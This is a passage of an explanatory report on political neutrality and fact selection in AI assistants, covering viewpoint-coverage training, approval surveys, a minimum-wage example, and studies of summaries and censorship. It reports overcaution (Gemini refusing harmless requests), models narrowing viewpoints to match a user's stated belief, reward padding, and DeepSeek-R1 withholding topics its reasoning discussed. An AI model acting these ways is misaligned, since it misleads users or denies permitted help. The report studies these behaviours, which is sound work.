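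This result is weak evidence, because the comparison included only seven models and 15 questions. With seven models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time. A plausible explanation, though, is that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. The study's two Llama models fit this explanation. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.3 had the higher OvertonScore. At the least, a developer shouldn't assume that reducing slant will add viewpoints.

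### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, ordinary training already has some effect on coverage, moving models towards longer answers that combine what the untrained model would have spread over several answers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained for coverage directly, using a method called OP-GRPO.

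The researchers started with a large set of social situations, each with a list of viewpoints that a model had written and people had reviewed. For each situation, the model in training wrote several answers, each containing a list of viewpoints and a readable summary. A second model compared the listed viewpoints with the reference list and matched each one to at most one reference, so that an answer couldn't get credit twice for the same idea. An answer could get up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct and up to 0.2 for its format. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for their situation.

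The method raised coverage on test situations from the same data. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when the researchers only instructed it to give several viewpoints. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such an instruction. But on questions adapted from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the best trained model, 0.441 to 0.428. Some of the trained models' advantage on the original test probably came from learning what that data set's lists look like.

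When Fu and colleagues removed the small reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training because the model padded its list to pick up more matches. With the reward, length levelled off. But giving distinctness the same weight as coverage cut the score on situations with five reference viewpoints from 54.6 to 43.7.

None of the rewards measures validity. The model loses no reward for listing a viewpoint that nobody holds, or one that rests on a false claim, as long as it differs from the others on the list. A developer who used this method would need to add a penalty for both.

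### Maximum equal approval

In 2025, Stray proposed defining neutrality as maximum equal approval, which researchers could test with surveys. Stray and colleagues have since made the definition precise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval an answer gets from each of two opposing sides. They first discard any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

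To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, almost all from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer, limited to 150 words, gave each side one paragraph of equal length and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

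The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party, which was sensible, since most participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. They converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1. The average scores across all 20 issues were as follows.

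| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (written by GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

On these averages, the definition rules out Grok's default because both sides prefer the balanced answer. It rules out Gemini's because liberals like it no more than the balanced answer and conservatives like it less. It rules out Llama's in the same way, by comparison with Claude's. Of the remaining answers, the balanced one wins because it has the smallest gap, 0.01. The gap is 0.06 for Claude's default, 0.12 for GPT's, and more than 0.25 for each of the two one-sided answers.

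Grok's gap is as small as the balanced answer's, so a test that measured only the gap would rate the two equally. A refusal could also pass such a test if it annoyed both sides equally. The definition therefore requires high approval as well as equal approval.

Stray and colleagues made the choice separately for each of the 20 issues, and the balanced answer won on 12. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. People who disagree about a policy can therefore often agree on what makes a good answer about it.

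The comparison does not show that GPT is better than the other models, because GPT was given detailed instructions for the balanced answers, while the instructions for the default answers were little more than a word limit. Other models might have done as well with the same detailed instructions. The participants were also all American and were rating answers to other people's questions. People asking their own questions may be less patient with a paragraph for the other side.

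### Which way the default answers leaned

On average, liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT. But on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most of the defaults were more popular with conservatives.

Grok's average gap of 0.01 is misleading because its leans on different topics largely cancelled out. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. A user who asks only about deportation still gets an answer that leans conservative.

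A gap in approval doesn't prove that an answer was unfair, because the facts may favour one side. But the facts alone are unlikely to explain this gap, since the 20 issues were mostly questions of value and the balanced answers show that a model could have closed most of it.

### The price of balance

People slightly prefer an answer that takes their side to a balanced one. Conservatives' average approval was 0.74 for the conservative answer and 0.68 for the balanced one, while liberals' was 0.75 for the liberal answer and 0.69 for the balanced one. A developer who adopts balanced answers therefore probably won't drive many partisans away.

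Some issues were much harder. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting to the other side being included at all. That is understandable, since someone who believes that abortion kills a child may think it wrong to present the case for it. No wording would satisfy that person, and an assistant that left out the other side to please them would lose everyone else's approval.

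Some participants complained of false both-sidesism, where the assistant presented two sides but they saw only one. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Among comments on strongly disliked answers, this complaint appeared in 10% of those about balanced answers and 6% of those about default ones. But people strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default ones, so the complaint appeared in roughly 0.4% of all ratings for each type.

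### Equal room or due weight

The balanced answers gave both sides the same number of words. Wikipedia's editors instead follow a rule they call due weight, which gives each significant viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view held by only a tiny minority may get no mention in the main article. Stray presented maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but the two can give very different results because Wikipedia's rule depends on what reliable sources have published, regardless of public opinion, while approval depends entirely on what people think of the answer.

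Due weight is better for questions of fact. If twenty good studies find that carbon taxes cut emissions and one weak study finds that they don't, the weak study deserves a sentence at most, because giving it equal room would be false balance.

Due weight has a serious drawback on questions of value, because it gives less room to people who publish little, regardless of the merits of their views. Economists write much of the literature on carbon taxes and mostly favour them, so an answer that followed the literature would give opponents little room. Yet economists have no special authority on whether it is fair to charge people who have to drive to work.

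Whether the sides get equal room depends on how one counts the viewpoints. An answer on the carbon tax might present supporters, opponents who worry about the cost to poorer households, and opponents who prefer regulation. If each of the three gets 50 words, opponents get 100 words and supporters 50. If the assistant treats all the opponents as one side, each side gets 75. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting a perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. The simplest remedy is to divide the space between the sides first and then between the reasons within each side.

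Many questions have more than two sides, and Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing which to include. If an answer has room for k viewpoints, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have one of them. With four places, a quarter of the population is enough. They acknowledge that this rule represents people rather than ideas. Applying it to a question of fact would be a mistake, because American creationists, for example, are numerous enough to get one of three places in an answer on human evolution.

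An assistant should use something like due weight for the factual parts of an answer and give the main sides of a disagreement about values roughly equal room. Exactly equal word counts matter less than whether each side would accept its paragraph as a good statement of its case.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Each of these rules favours someone, and *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* argues that this is unavoidable. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Neutrality expresses values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that an assistant was neutral either, since its effects are uncertain and its developer's intentions are hard to establish. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with political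 views produce the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular conversation.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but developers don't need it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the paper quotes, held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". In Stray and colleagues' survey, the balanced answer was closer to neutral than the one-sided answers by any sensible measure, even though the researchers' choice of issues and sides was open to dispute. The paper's eight approximations of neutrality are as follows.

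| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The assistant says something related without answering | The user may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | The assistant presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and someone must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The assistant labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
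| Uniform neutrality | The assistant responds alike to different users and to comparable topics | It can't adapt to a user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's own leanings | It can reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers and misinformation |

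Several of these achieve neutrality by giving users less information. Refusal withholds it, and avoidance usually does too. In the paper's example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. Reflective neutrality is worse in one respect, because users with different politics could get different pictures of the same facts and never find out.

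Reasonable pluralism, which is close to Overton pluralism, avoids these problems, but a model can overuse it. In the paper, researchers asked models about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints 69% of the time. That figure is approximate because a grader model labelled the answers, and it agreed with people in only about three-quarters of the cases they checked.

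### Whether approval rewards pleasing answers

An assistant trained to win approval might learn to please people at the expense of informing them. Models already tend to do this with individual users. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed their own belief.

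Stray and colleagues hope that asking both sides will prevent this. They expect each side to mark an answer down for stating that side's case weakly or repeating its opponents' misleading claims, so an answer that satisfies both should be fairly accurate. They present this as a hypothesis for future work, and their results support only part of it.

The requirement does catch an omission that hurts one side. Answers that left out the conservative case scored 0.47 with conservatives. But the people an omission favours hardly notice it. Participants rated a balanced answer about as fair as one that argued only for their own side, and if anything slightly less fair. So a reader's sense of fairness is a poor guide to whether an answer is complete, and only the other side's objections protect against omissions.

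So nobody will object if an answer leaves out a fact that neither side wants to hear or that neither side knows. The carbon tax burdens poorer households, and a rebate can offset that burden. Each of these facts is unwelcome to some people, so an answer that omits both might well score higher with both sides. Participants in the survey saw a single answer and had no list of relevant facts to check it against, so they could not have marked it down for leaving out a fact without saying so.

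Participants' comments give some reason for concern. Of the people who liked a default answer, 24% praised its accuracy, compared with 13% for balanced answers. The figures for evidence, such as data or studies, were 10% and 3%. The balanced answers may have been just as accurate, since people mention whatever strikes them most, and in a balanced answer that was often the balance. But fitting an opening, two cases and a conclusion into 150 words leaves little room for evidence, and the high approval scores suggest that most readers did not mind.

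A developer can keep the benefits of maximum equal approval by first deciding which facts an answer must contain. It would discard every candidate answer that omits or misstates any of them, then ask both sides to rate the rest. Approval would still influence the wording, the order and the choice of arguments, but an answer on the carbon tax could no longer score higher by leaving out the burden or the rebate.

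## Deciding which facts belong in the answer

Developers have to decide which facts an answer needs, as well as check that each statement is true, because an assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose that 20 equally good studies have examined whether a policy causes job losses, and that 8 found losses while 12 found none. An assistant cites three of the studies, all of which found losses. Readers tend to treat the evidence they see as a fair sample of all the evidence. Three studies picked at random from the 20 would all have found losses only about 5% of the time (8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18), so a sensible reader will conclude that most of the studies found losses.

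Psychologists call it paltering when a person deliberately misleads others with true statements. An assistant can mislead people this way by accident, for example if its training text discusses those three studies more often than the other seventeen.

### Truth and relevance

The Swedish political scientist Jörgen Westerståhl faced this problem when he tried to measure whether news reporting was objective. In 1983 he published a scheme that divides objectivity into factuality and impartiality. Factuality requires a report's contents to be true and relevant. Impartiality requires balance between the sides and neutral presentation, such as writing "tax cut" rather than "tax relief" or "tax giveaway".

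A fact-checker can settle whether a statement is true by comparing it with the evidence, but this doesn't establish whether the statement is relevant, which also depends on the question and the person asking it. For example, the US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. That fact is highly relevant when someone asks whether low pay has kept up with prices, but hardly relevant when someone asks how restaurants report tips to the tax authorities.

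Westerståhl had applied his criteria in eight major studies of news content but did not think they were enough. He suggested adding an "interest theory" to deal with what he called the fundamental problem, the significance of different news items. *Assertoric Validity in Journalistic News Judgment* (1991), a Canadian dissertation, similarly argues that neither the truth of a report nor journalistic convention can establish that an editor was right to run it. Editors know their readers and can argue about each day's stories, but an AI developer has to settle its approach before users ask their questions, so it needs tests of relevance it can write down.

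### Tests of relevance and where they fail

One test is whether a fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Under a similar test in American securities law, set by the Supreme Court in 1976, companies must tell shareholders a fact before a vote if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. OpenAI has a similar rule against withholding information that would "materially change" a user's understanding.

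This test goes wrong when someone applies it to one fact at a time. Suppose two large trials each show that a drug works. Removing either one would leave the conclusion unchanged because the other still supports it, so an assistant that tested each trial separately could drop both. The test's result also depends on what the reasonable reader values. Someone who thinks the state shouldn't set wages won't change their mind when they hear about poverty rates, but poverty is still relevant to the minimum wage.

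A developer can instead ask whether an informed person on either side would consider the answer incomplete without the fact. This test catches partisan omissions but, like approval ratings, it fails when both sides overlook the same thing. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that analyses news from a progressive and a conservative standpoint and then lists what neither one addresses. For articles about Kashmir, the missing items consistently included independent verification of the casualty figures and prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement. The test also lets in too many facts, since committed partisans can always name another one. On a settled question, it would let opponents of vaccination fill the answer with anecdotes.

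Some facts are necessary because another figure is misleading without them. If an assistant reports that a drug doubles the risk of a blood clot, the reader needs to know whether the risk rises from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10 or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A comparison or a date can matter as much as a base rate. This is probably the easiest test to apply consistently, because it doesn't depend on political views. But it can't show whether the original figure belonged in the answer, and there is often more than one honest comparison.

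The simplest test is whether the user asked for the fact. This saves people time and stops an assistant from turning every answer into a lecture. But people often don't know what to ask. Someone who wants to know the maximum dose of paracetamol may not think to ask about liver disease. Questions can also be loaded. Under this test, a user who asks "How many jobs would a $17 minimum wage destroy?" would be told about the costs of the policy and none of the benefits.

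A reasonable procedure is to start with the facts the user asked for, then add those needed to interpret them, and then any others that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Informed people on each side can review the result, and someone on neither side should review it too. When there isn't room for everything, the assistant should drop facts that only add detail before it drops facts that change the meaning of the rest.

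### The minimum wage in 30 words and in 150

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a non-partisan agency that estimates the effects of bills before Congress. Its latest full estimate for the federal minimum wage appears to be the December 2023 report *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488*, on a bill to raise the minimum to $17 by July 2029. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online calculator last updated in January 2024, uses the same bill as its default.

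The report estimates that, without the bill, 8.9 million workers would earn less than $17 an hour in an average week in 2029. The bill would leave about 0.7 million people jobless, and the remaining workers, over 8 million, would get a raise. Many of the 9.7 million people who would otherwise earn slightly more than $17 an hour would get one too. The number of people in poverty would fall by 0.4 million.

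Suppose a user asks what a $17 federal minimum wage would do. In 30 words, an assistant could answer:

> The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that raising the minimum wage to $17 by 2029 would increase pay for over 8 million workers, leave 700,000 jobless and lift 400,000 people out of poverty.

In 150 words, it could answer:

> In December 2023 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimated the effects of raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 by July 2029. Over 8 million workers would earn more. About 700,000 more people, or 0.4% of the workforce, would be jobless in an average week, many of them young people with little education. The job losses are uncertain, with a one-in-three chance of zero to 500,000 and a one-in-three chance of 500,000 to 1.4 million. Studies differ on how employers respond. Low-paid workers as a group would gain,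 because the raises would exceed the lost pay, and the number of people in poverty would fall by about 400,000, or roughly 1%. Prices would rise and business owners would earn less. Effects would be smaller where state minimum wages are already high. The estimate assumed that Congress would act by May 2024, which it did not.

The 1% comes from comparing CBO's figure with the 36.8 million people the Census Bureau counted as poor in 2023. Omitting any fact from an answer makes the policy look better or worse.

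| Fact | In 30 words | In 150 words | Side that an omission helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 8 million workers get a raise | Yes | Yes | Opponents |
| About 700,000 more people are jobless | Yes | Yes | Supporters |
| Many of the jobless are young and have little education | No | Yes | Supporters |
| Poverty falls by only about 1% | No | Yes | Supporters |
| Prices rise and business owners earn less | No | Yes | Supporters |
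| The job losses are 0.4% of the workforce | No | Yes | Opponents |
| Raises exceed the pay lost through joblessness | No | Yes | Opponents |
| CBO's median estimate of job losses is 500,000 | No | No | Opponents |
| The federal deficit grows by $46 billion over ten years | No | No | Supporters |

The 30-word answer is fair for its length because it includes the main gains and the main loss. But it drops the words "in an average week", so a reader may think 700,000 people would lose their jobs permanently. CBO explains that the figure could mean a small group out of work indefinitely, or a large group who move in and out of work and earn more while employed. Leaving this out helps opponents. A 15-word answer would have to omit the raises, the job losses or the poverty figure. Tests that demand very short answers, such as the Washington Post's short-answer test, can force omissions like these.

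The longer answer still involves choices. One is between CBO's mean estimate of 700,000 job losses and its median of 500,000. CBO emphasises the mean because it reflects the chance of very large losses, while the true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median. The assistant also chose to compare the job losses with the whole workforce, which gives 0.4%. Comparing them with the 8.9 million workers whom the bill directly affects would have given about 8%. Both percentages are correct, but a supporter of the bill would quote the first and an opponent the second. The assistant should give both if it has room for ten more words.

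Neither answer contains any viewpoints. If the user had asked whether Congress should pass the bill, the answer would also have to give the reasons for and against, and leave out some of these facts to make room.

### How facts persuade

The choice of facts matters partly because people in experiments don't ignore unwelcome facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers gave the model a side to argue and one of eight prompts, most of which set a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

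Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so this is a correlation, and its strength is very uncertain (the estimate is 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99). Other changes that increased the number of claims, including extra training, generally increased persuasion too. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

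All these conversations were one-sided by design, and the issues included a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Models could therefore find enough supporting facts to move people towards positions across the spectrum. Many of the conversations would have scored well on a count of accurate claims.

The claims also became less accurate as the models used more of them. When the prompt told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Removing every false claim would probably have preserved most of the persuasive effect.

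These models are now more than a year old, and the researchers asked them to be persuasive, which few users do. The fall in accuracy is still a reason to be cautious about fixing omissions by asking for more facts, since a model may add less certain claims.

### Omission and framing in AI summaries

Summaries are useful for studying selection because researchers can compare them with the original. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examines 41,331 summaries that the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet produced from 13,777 American news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

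This measure counts only the sentences that a summary contains, so a summary that only repeated the article's first sentence would score 100%. A developer who wants to detect omissions needs a second measure. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) offers several. In one, a model writes questions about the facts in a set of source texts, answers each question from the sources and again from the output under test, and compares the answers. If the sources state how many people would lose their jobs and the output doesn't, the method records a gap, but someone still has to decide whether that gap matters.

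Xia and colleagues also found that the summaries toned down political slant. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries. The browsers gave more neutral summaries to 41% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those that criticised them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. The researchers think the difference between the parties may simply reflect how the articles express their stance. For example, if praise consists mostly of adjectives and criticism mostly of reported events, a faithful summary will lose more of the praise.

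*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift towards the centre in news summaries by nine models. The researchers used one model to score all the summaries, and they also found that models tend to rate articles as centrist, so the scoring may account for some of the drift.

Neutral wording may even make the selection of facts harder to notice. Readers can often tell from a partisan article's tone that its author has a side. If a summary keeps the author's choice of facts but drops the angry adjectives, readers lose that clue. Xia and colleagues measured slant from tone, framing and evaluative language, so their results don't rule this out.

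Summaries can distort in other ways. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), models changed the framing of the original in about 22% of cases, judging by shifts in sentiment, and gave too much weight to its opening in about 6%. Favouring the opening does little harm with a news story, where reporters put the main facts first, but more harm with a scientific paper that lists its limitations at the end.

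Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *JANUS*, on how a company's aims affect the presentation of facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model configurations summarised the facts twice. One system prompt asked for a plain summary to support the decision, and the other added a role and a goal, such as encouraging people to take part. Neither prompt included an instruction to hide anything.

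Giannouris and colleagues scored selection as

share of favourable facts included − share of adverse facts included

and compared the two summaries. A summary with all three favourable facts and two of the adverse ones would score 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. In practice the goal made almost no difference to this score. With a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But favourable facts moved ahead of adverse ones, with the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rising by about 11 percentage points. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

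The tiny effect on selection is only limited reassurance, because a model given six short facts has room for all of them, whereas an assistant answering an open question chooses from hundreds. The result does show that an answer can pass a checklist of facts and still push readers one way. Developers should therefore check order and wording separately, especially where a business has written the system prompt. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, so this kind of distortion isn't inevitable.

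### Detecting facts that a model withholds

It is hard to prove that a model withheld a fact, because it may never have learned it. Researchers can sometimes check by using a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored, then compared its reasoning with its final answers.

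Only 12 of the prompts produced an error or a blank reply. Counting only these refusals would miss another 72 cases, about 11%, in which the model's reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires and global warming, produced either result.

To find out what was missing, Qiu and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, treated its output as the expected answer, and listed the words that appeared only in that output. For topics about specific events, the missing words included "transparency" and "fact", but also "dimension" and "core", which look more like essay-planning vocabulary than censored information. The 72 off-topic answers are therefore stronger evidence than the word lists.

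The method can't detect a fact that never enters the working. About a quarter of the prompts on historical issues led to censorship, yet for history in general the expected and actual answers were very similar. The researchers suggest that the model may have avoided the subject in its working too. Researchers also can't use the method where a developer hides the working.

Another approach is to compare languages, because a model that gives a fact in one language and avoids it in another is unlikely to lack the information. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that when four Chinese models would not help with a political request in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese they were more likely to deflect, for example by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

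Later models do not necessarily answer more openly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on ten questions about Taiwan's status asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 passed none, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat had passed five. Ten questions are too few to measure a trend, but the result is a reason to repeat such audits for each new version.

### Choosing sources on the web

An assistant that searches the web chooses sources before it chooses facts, and the people who wrote those sources have already chosen which facts to include. The CBO report on the $17 minimum wage shows how much those choices can differ.

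- Bobby Scott's office (2023) announced that up to 19 million workers would get a raise and that the bill would lift 400,000 people out of poverty. Scott was the senior Democrat on the House committee for education and the workforce.
- American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from a centre-right think tank, highlighted the loss of 700,000 jobs and called the bill a failure against poverty because "only 400,000 more Americans" would escape it.
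- The Washington Times (2023), a conservative newspaper, opened its story with raises for "millions of workers" and about 700,000 people out of a job.

Scott's 19 million combines the 8.9 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $17 with the 9.7 million who would otherwise earn slightly more. CBO expected some of the 8.9 million to lose their jobs and only "many" of the 9.7 million to benefit, so the statement is true only because it includes "up to". The newsletter, however, is wrong that pay would rise by $151 billion by 2029, because CBO's figure covers the years to 2033. A fact-checker would catch the wrong date but would have no reason to object to the word "only".

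An assistant that relied on any one of these pages would repeat its author's emphasis. Citing one page from each side would help, but the assistant would still miss whatever both sides left out, such as CBO's range for the job losses. Citing several pages could also make one estimate look like several, since all three report the same study. The assistant should take the facts from the original report and use the partisan pages as evidence of what each side thinks.

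Outdated pages cause a different problem. In February 2021, CBO estimated that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment by 1.4 million and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Its 2023 estimates are about half as large, even though the proposed wage is higher, because wages had risen faster than CBO expected and newer research suggested that employers cut fewer jobs when the minimum rises. An assistant that relied on the 2021 report would exaggerate both the harm and the benefit. If it combined the 2023 jobs figure with the 2021 poverty figure, it would report 700,000 jobs lost and 900,000 people out of poverty, which would make the policy look much better than either report does.

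Even the original report is only one reading of the research. CBO acknowledges that many studies find little or no effect on employment from changes in the federal minimum wage, while many others find substantial job losses. An assistant should therefore attribute the estimate to CBO and mention the disagreement, as the 150-word answer does. It should also use neutral search terms, because searching for "minimum wage job losses" will tend to find pages about job losses.

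### Remedies

An assistant can't include every relevant fact, but it can say what it left out. This works best when it names the specific omission, such as "this doesn't cover the effect on prices", because a general note like "this is only a summary" doesn't tell readers what they could ask about. *NewsLens* lists such omissions for news stories, though its developers tried it on only a small collection of articles.

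Models are poor at detecting omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of acceptable answers that contained wrong items or lacked correct ones. Small models caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions, and when two items were missing, they recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing items. A leading model's results were more even, but it found real omissions no more often than its false-alarm rate would predict. The weakness persisted even when the models could see every candidate item. Asking a model whether it has left anything out is therefore a weak safeguard. Developers will probably do better to have a grader check separately whether each required fact is present.

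An assistant can keep answers short by offering some details instead of including them. This works for facts that readers can foresee wanting, such as the effect on tipped workers. But an assistant should include facts that change the meaning of the answer, such as the range for the job figure, because readers who don't know the figure is uncertain have no reason to ask for the range.

Citations help readers check whether a statement is true, and a link to the full CBO report also lets them find everything the assistant omitted. But few people will read a 16-page report after getting a summary, and Xia and colleagues point out that browser summaries exist to save people from reading the article. An omitted fact also has no citation to draw attention to it.

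Asking what the user needs is most useful when the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks about "the minimum wage bill" could mean the $17 proposal, the $15 bill described in *Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation to Increase Federal Minimum Wage to $15* (Josh Hawley's office, 2025), or the April 2026 bill for $25 described in NTD's *New Bill Would Push Federal Minimum Wage to $25*. Their effects would differ a great deal. For a $12 minimum, which is lower than any of these, CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* (2019) estimated that only 0.3 million workers would become jobless.

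Which facts belong in the answer also depends on why the user is asking. A café owner may need the date of each increase and the rules for tipped staff, while a student writing an essay needs to know what economists dispute. The assistant can ask a short question to find out, but people will soon tire of it if it does so every time. It is often better to state an assumption, such as "I'm assuming you mean the $17 bill", and answer. The assistant should ask about the user's task and not their politics, because giving different users different facts can easily become unequal treatment.

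## Training for fairness without making the facts worse

Once a developer has decided which viewpoints and facts belong in an answer, it can try to get a model to produce such answers by writing instructions or training the model further. Both methods can make the model's output less accurate, especially when the developer applies one idea of fairness to every request. The clearest evidence comes from image generators, because anyone can see that a picture is wrong, but researchers have found similar losses of accuracy in text.

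### System prompts and trained traits

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to change a model's behaviour, since it requires no retraining. Anthropic has added its political principles for Claude to the system prompt of its app. These principles include using neutral terms and making the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The company reports that a system prompt can make a substantial difference, but calls it "not a foolproof method".

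Anthropic writes the traits it wants Claude to have as short first-person descriptions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. It has trained models on political traits since early 2024 and has published seven of these traits as examples. In one, Claude declines to produce rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. In another, it acknowledges both traditional and progressive values when discussing social change.

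A model that learns a trait too well can withhold information from users. One of the seven traits is to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change their mindset. This is reasonable in a conversation about religion, but a parent who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism needs to hear that the belief is wrong, and a model that has learned not to challenge people might give only the figures. Training on the seven traits does not reward completeness, although completeness is among Anthropic's wider principles for Claude.

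It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Anthropic ran its published test of even-handedness on models that had both the training and the system prompt, so the scores don't show what each contributed. The test also doesn't check whether the answers are true. A company could settle both points by testing the same model with and without the trait training, on factual questions as well as political ones. Anthropic's report includes no such comparison.

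*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows what a better-controlled experiment might look like. The researchers wrote 3,240 pairs of political prompts and generated answers with four editorial slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They train a model on these answers with the slant labelled, then ask it for an answer labelled "UNBIASED". For comparison, they train one model without labels and another with the labels shuffled. If the model with shuffled labels were as even-handed as the one with correct labels, correct labelling couldn't explain the even-handedness.

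### What went wrong with Gemini's images

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis without anyone asking for them, as Huang, Yan and colleagues recount in *FACT-OR-FAIR* (2025). According to the Brookings analysis *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini also produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of US senators from the 1800s. Google soon stopped it from drawing people.

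Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of the product, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. As a result, some pictures were factually wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

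Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should get what they asked for. This distinction is sensible and clear. Google mistakenly applied a remedy for the first kind of request to the second.

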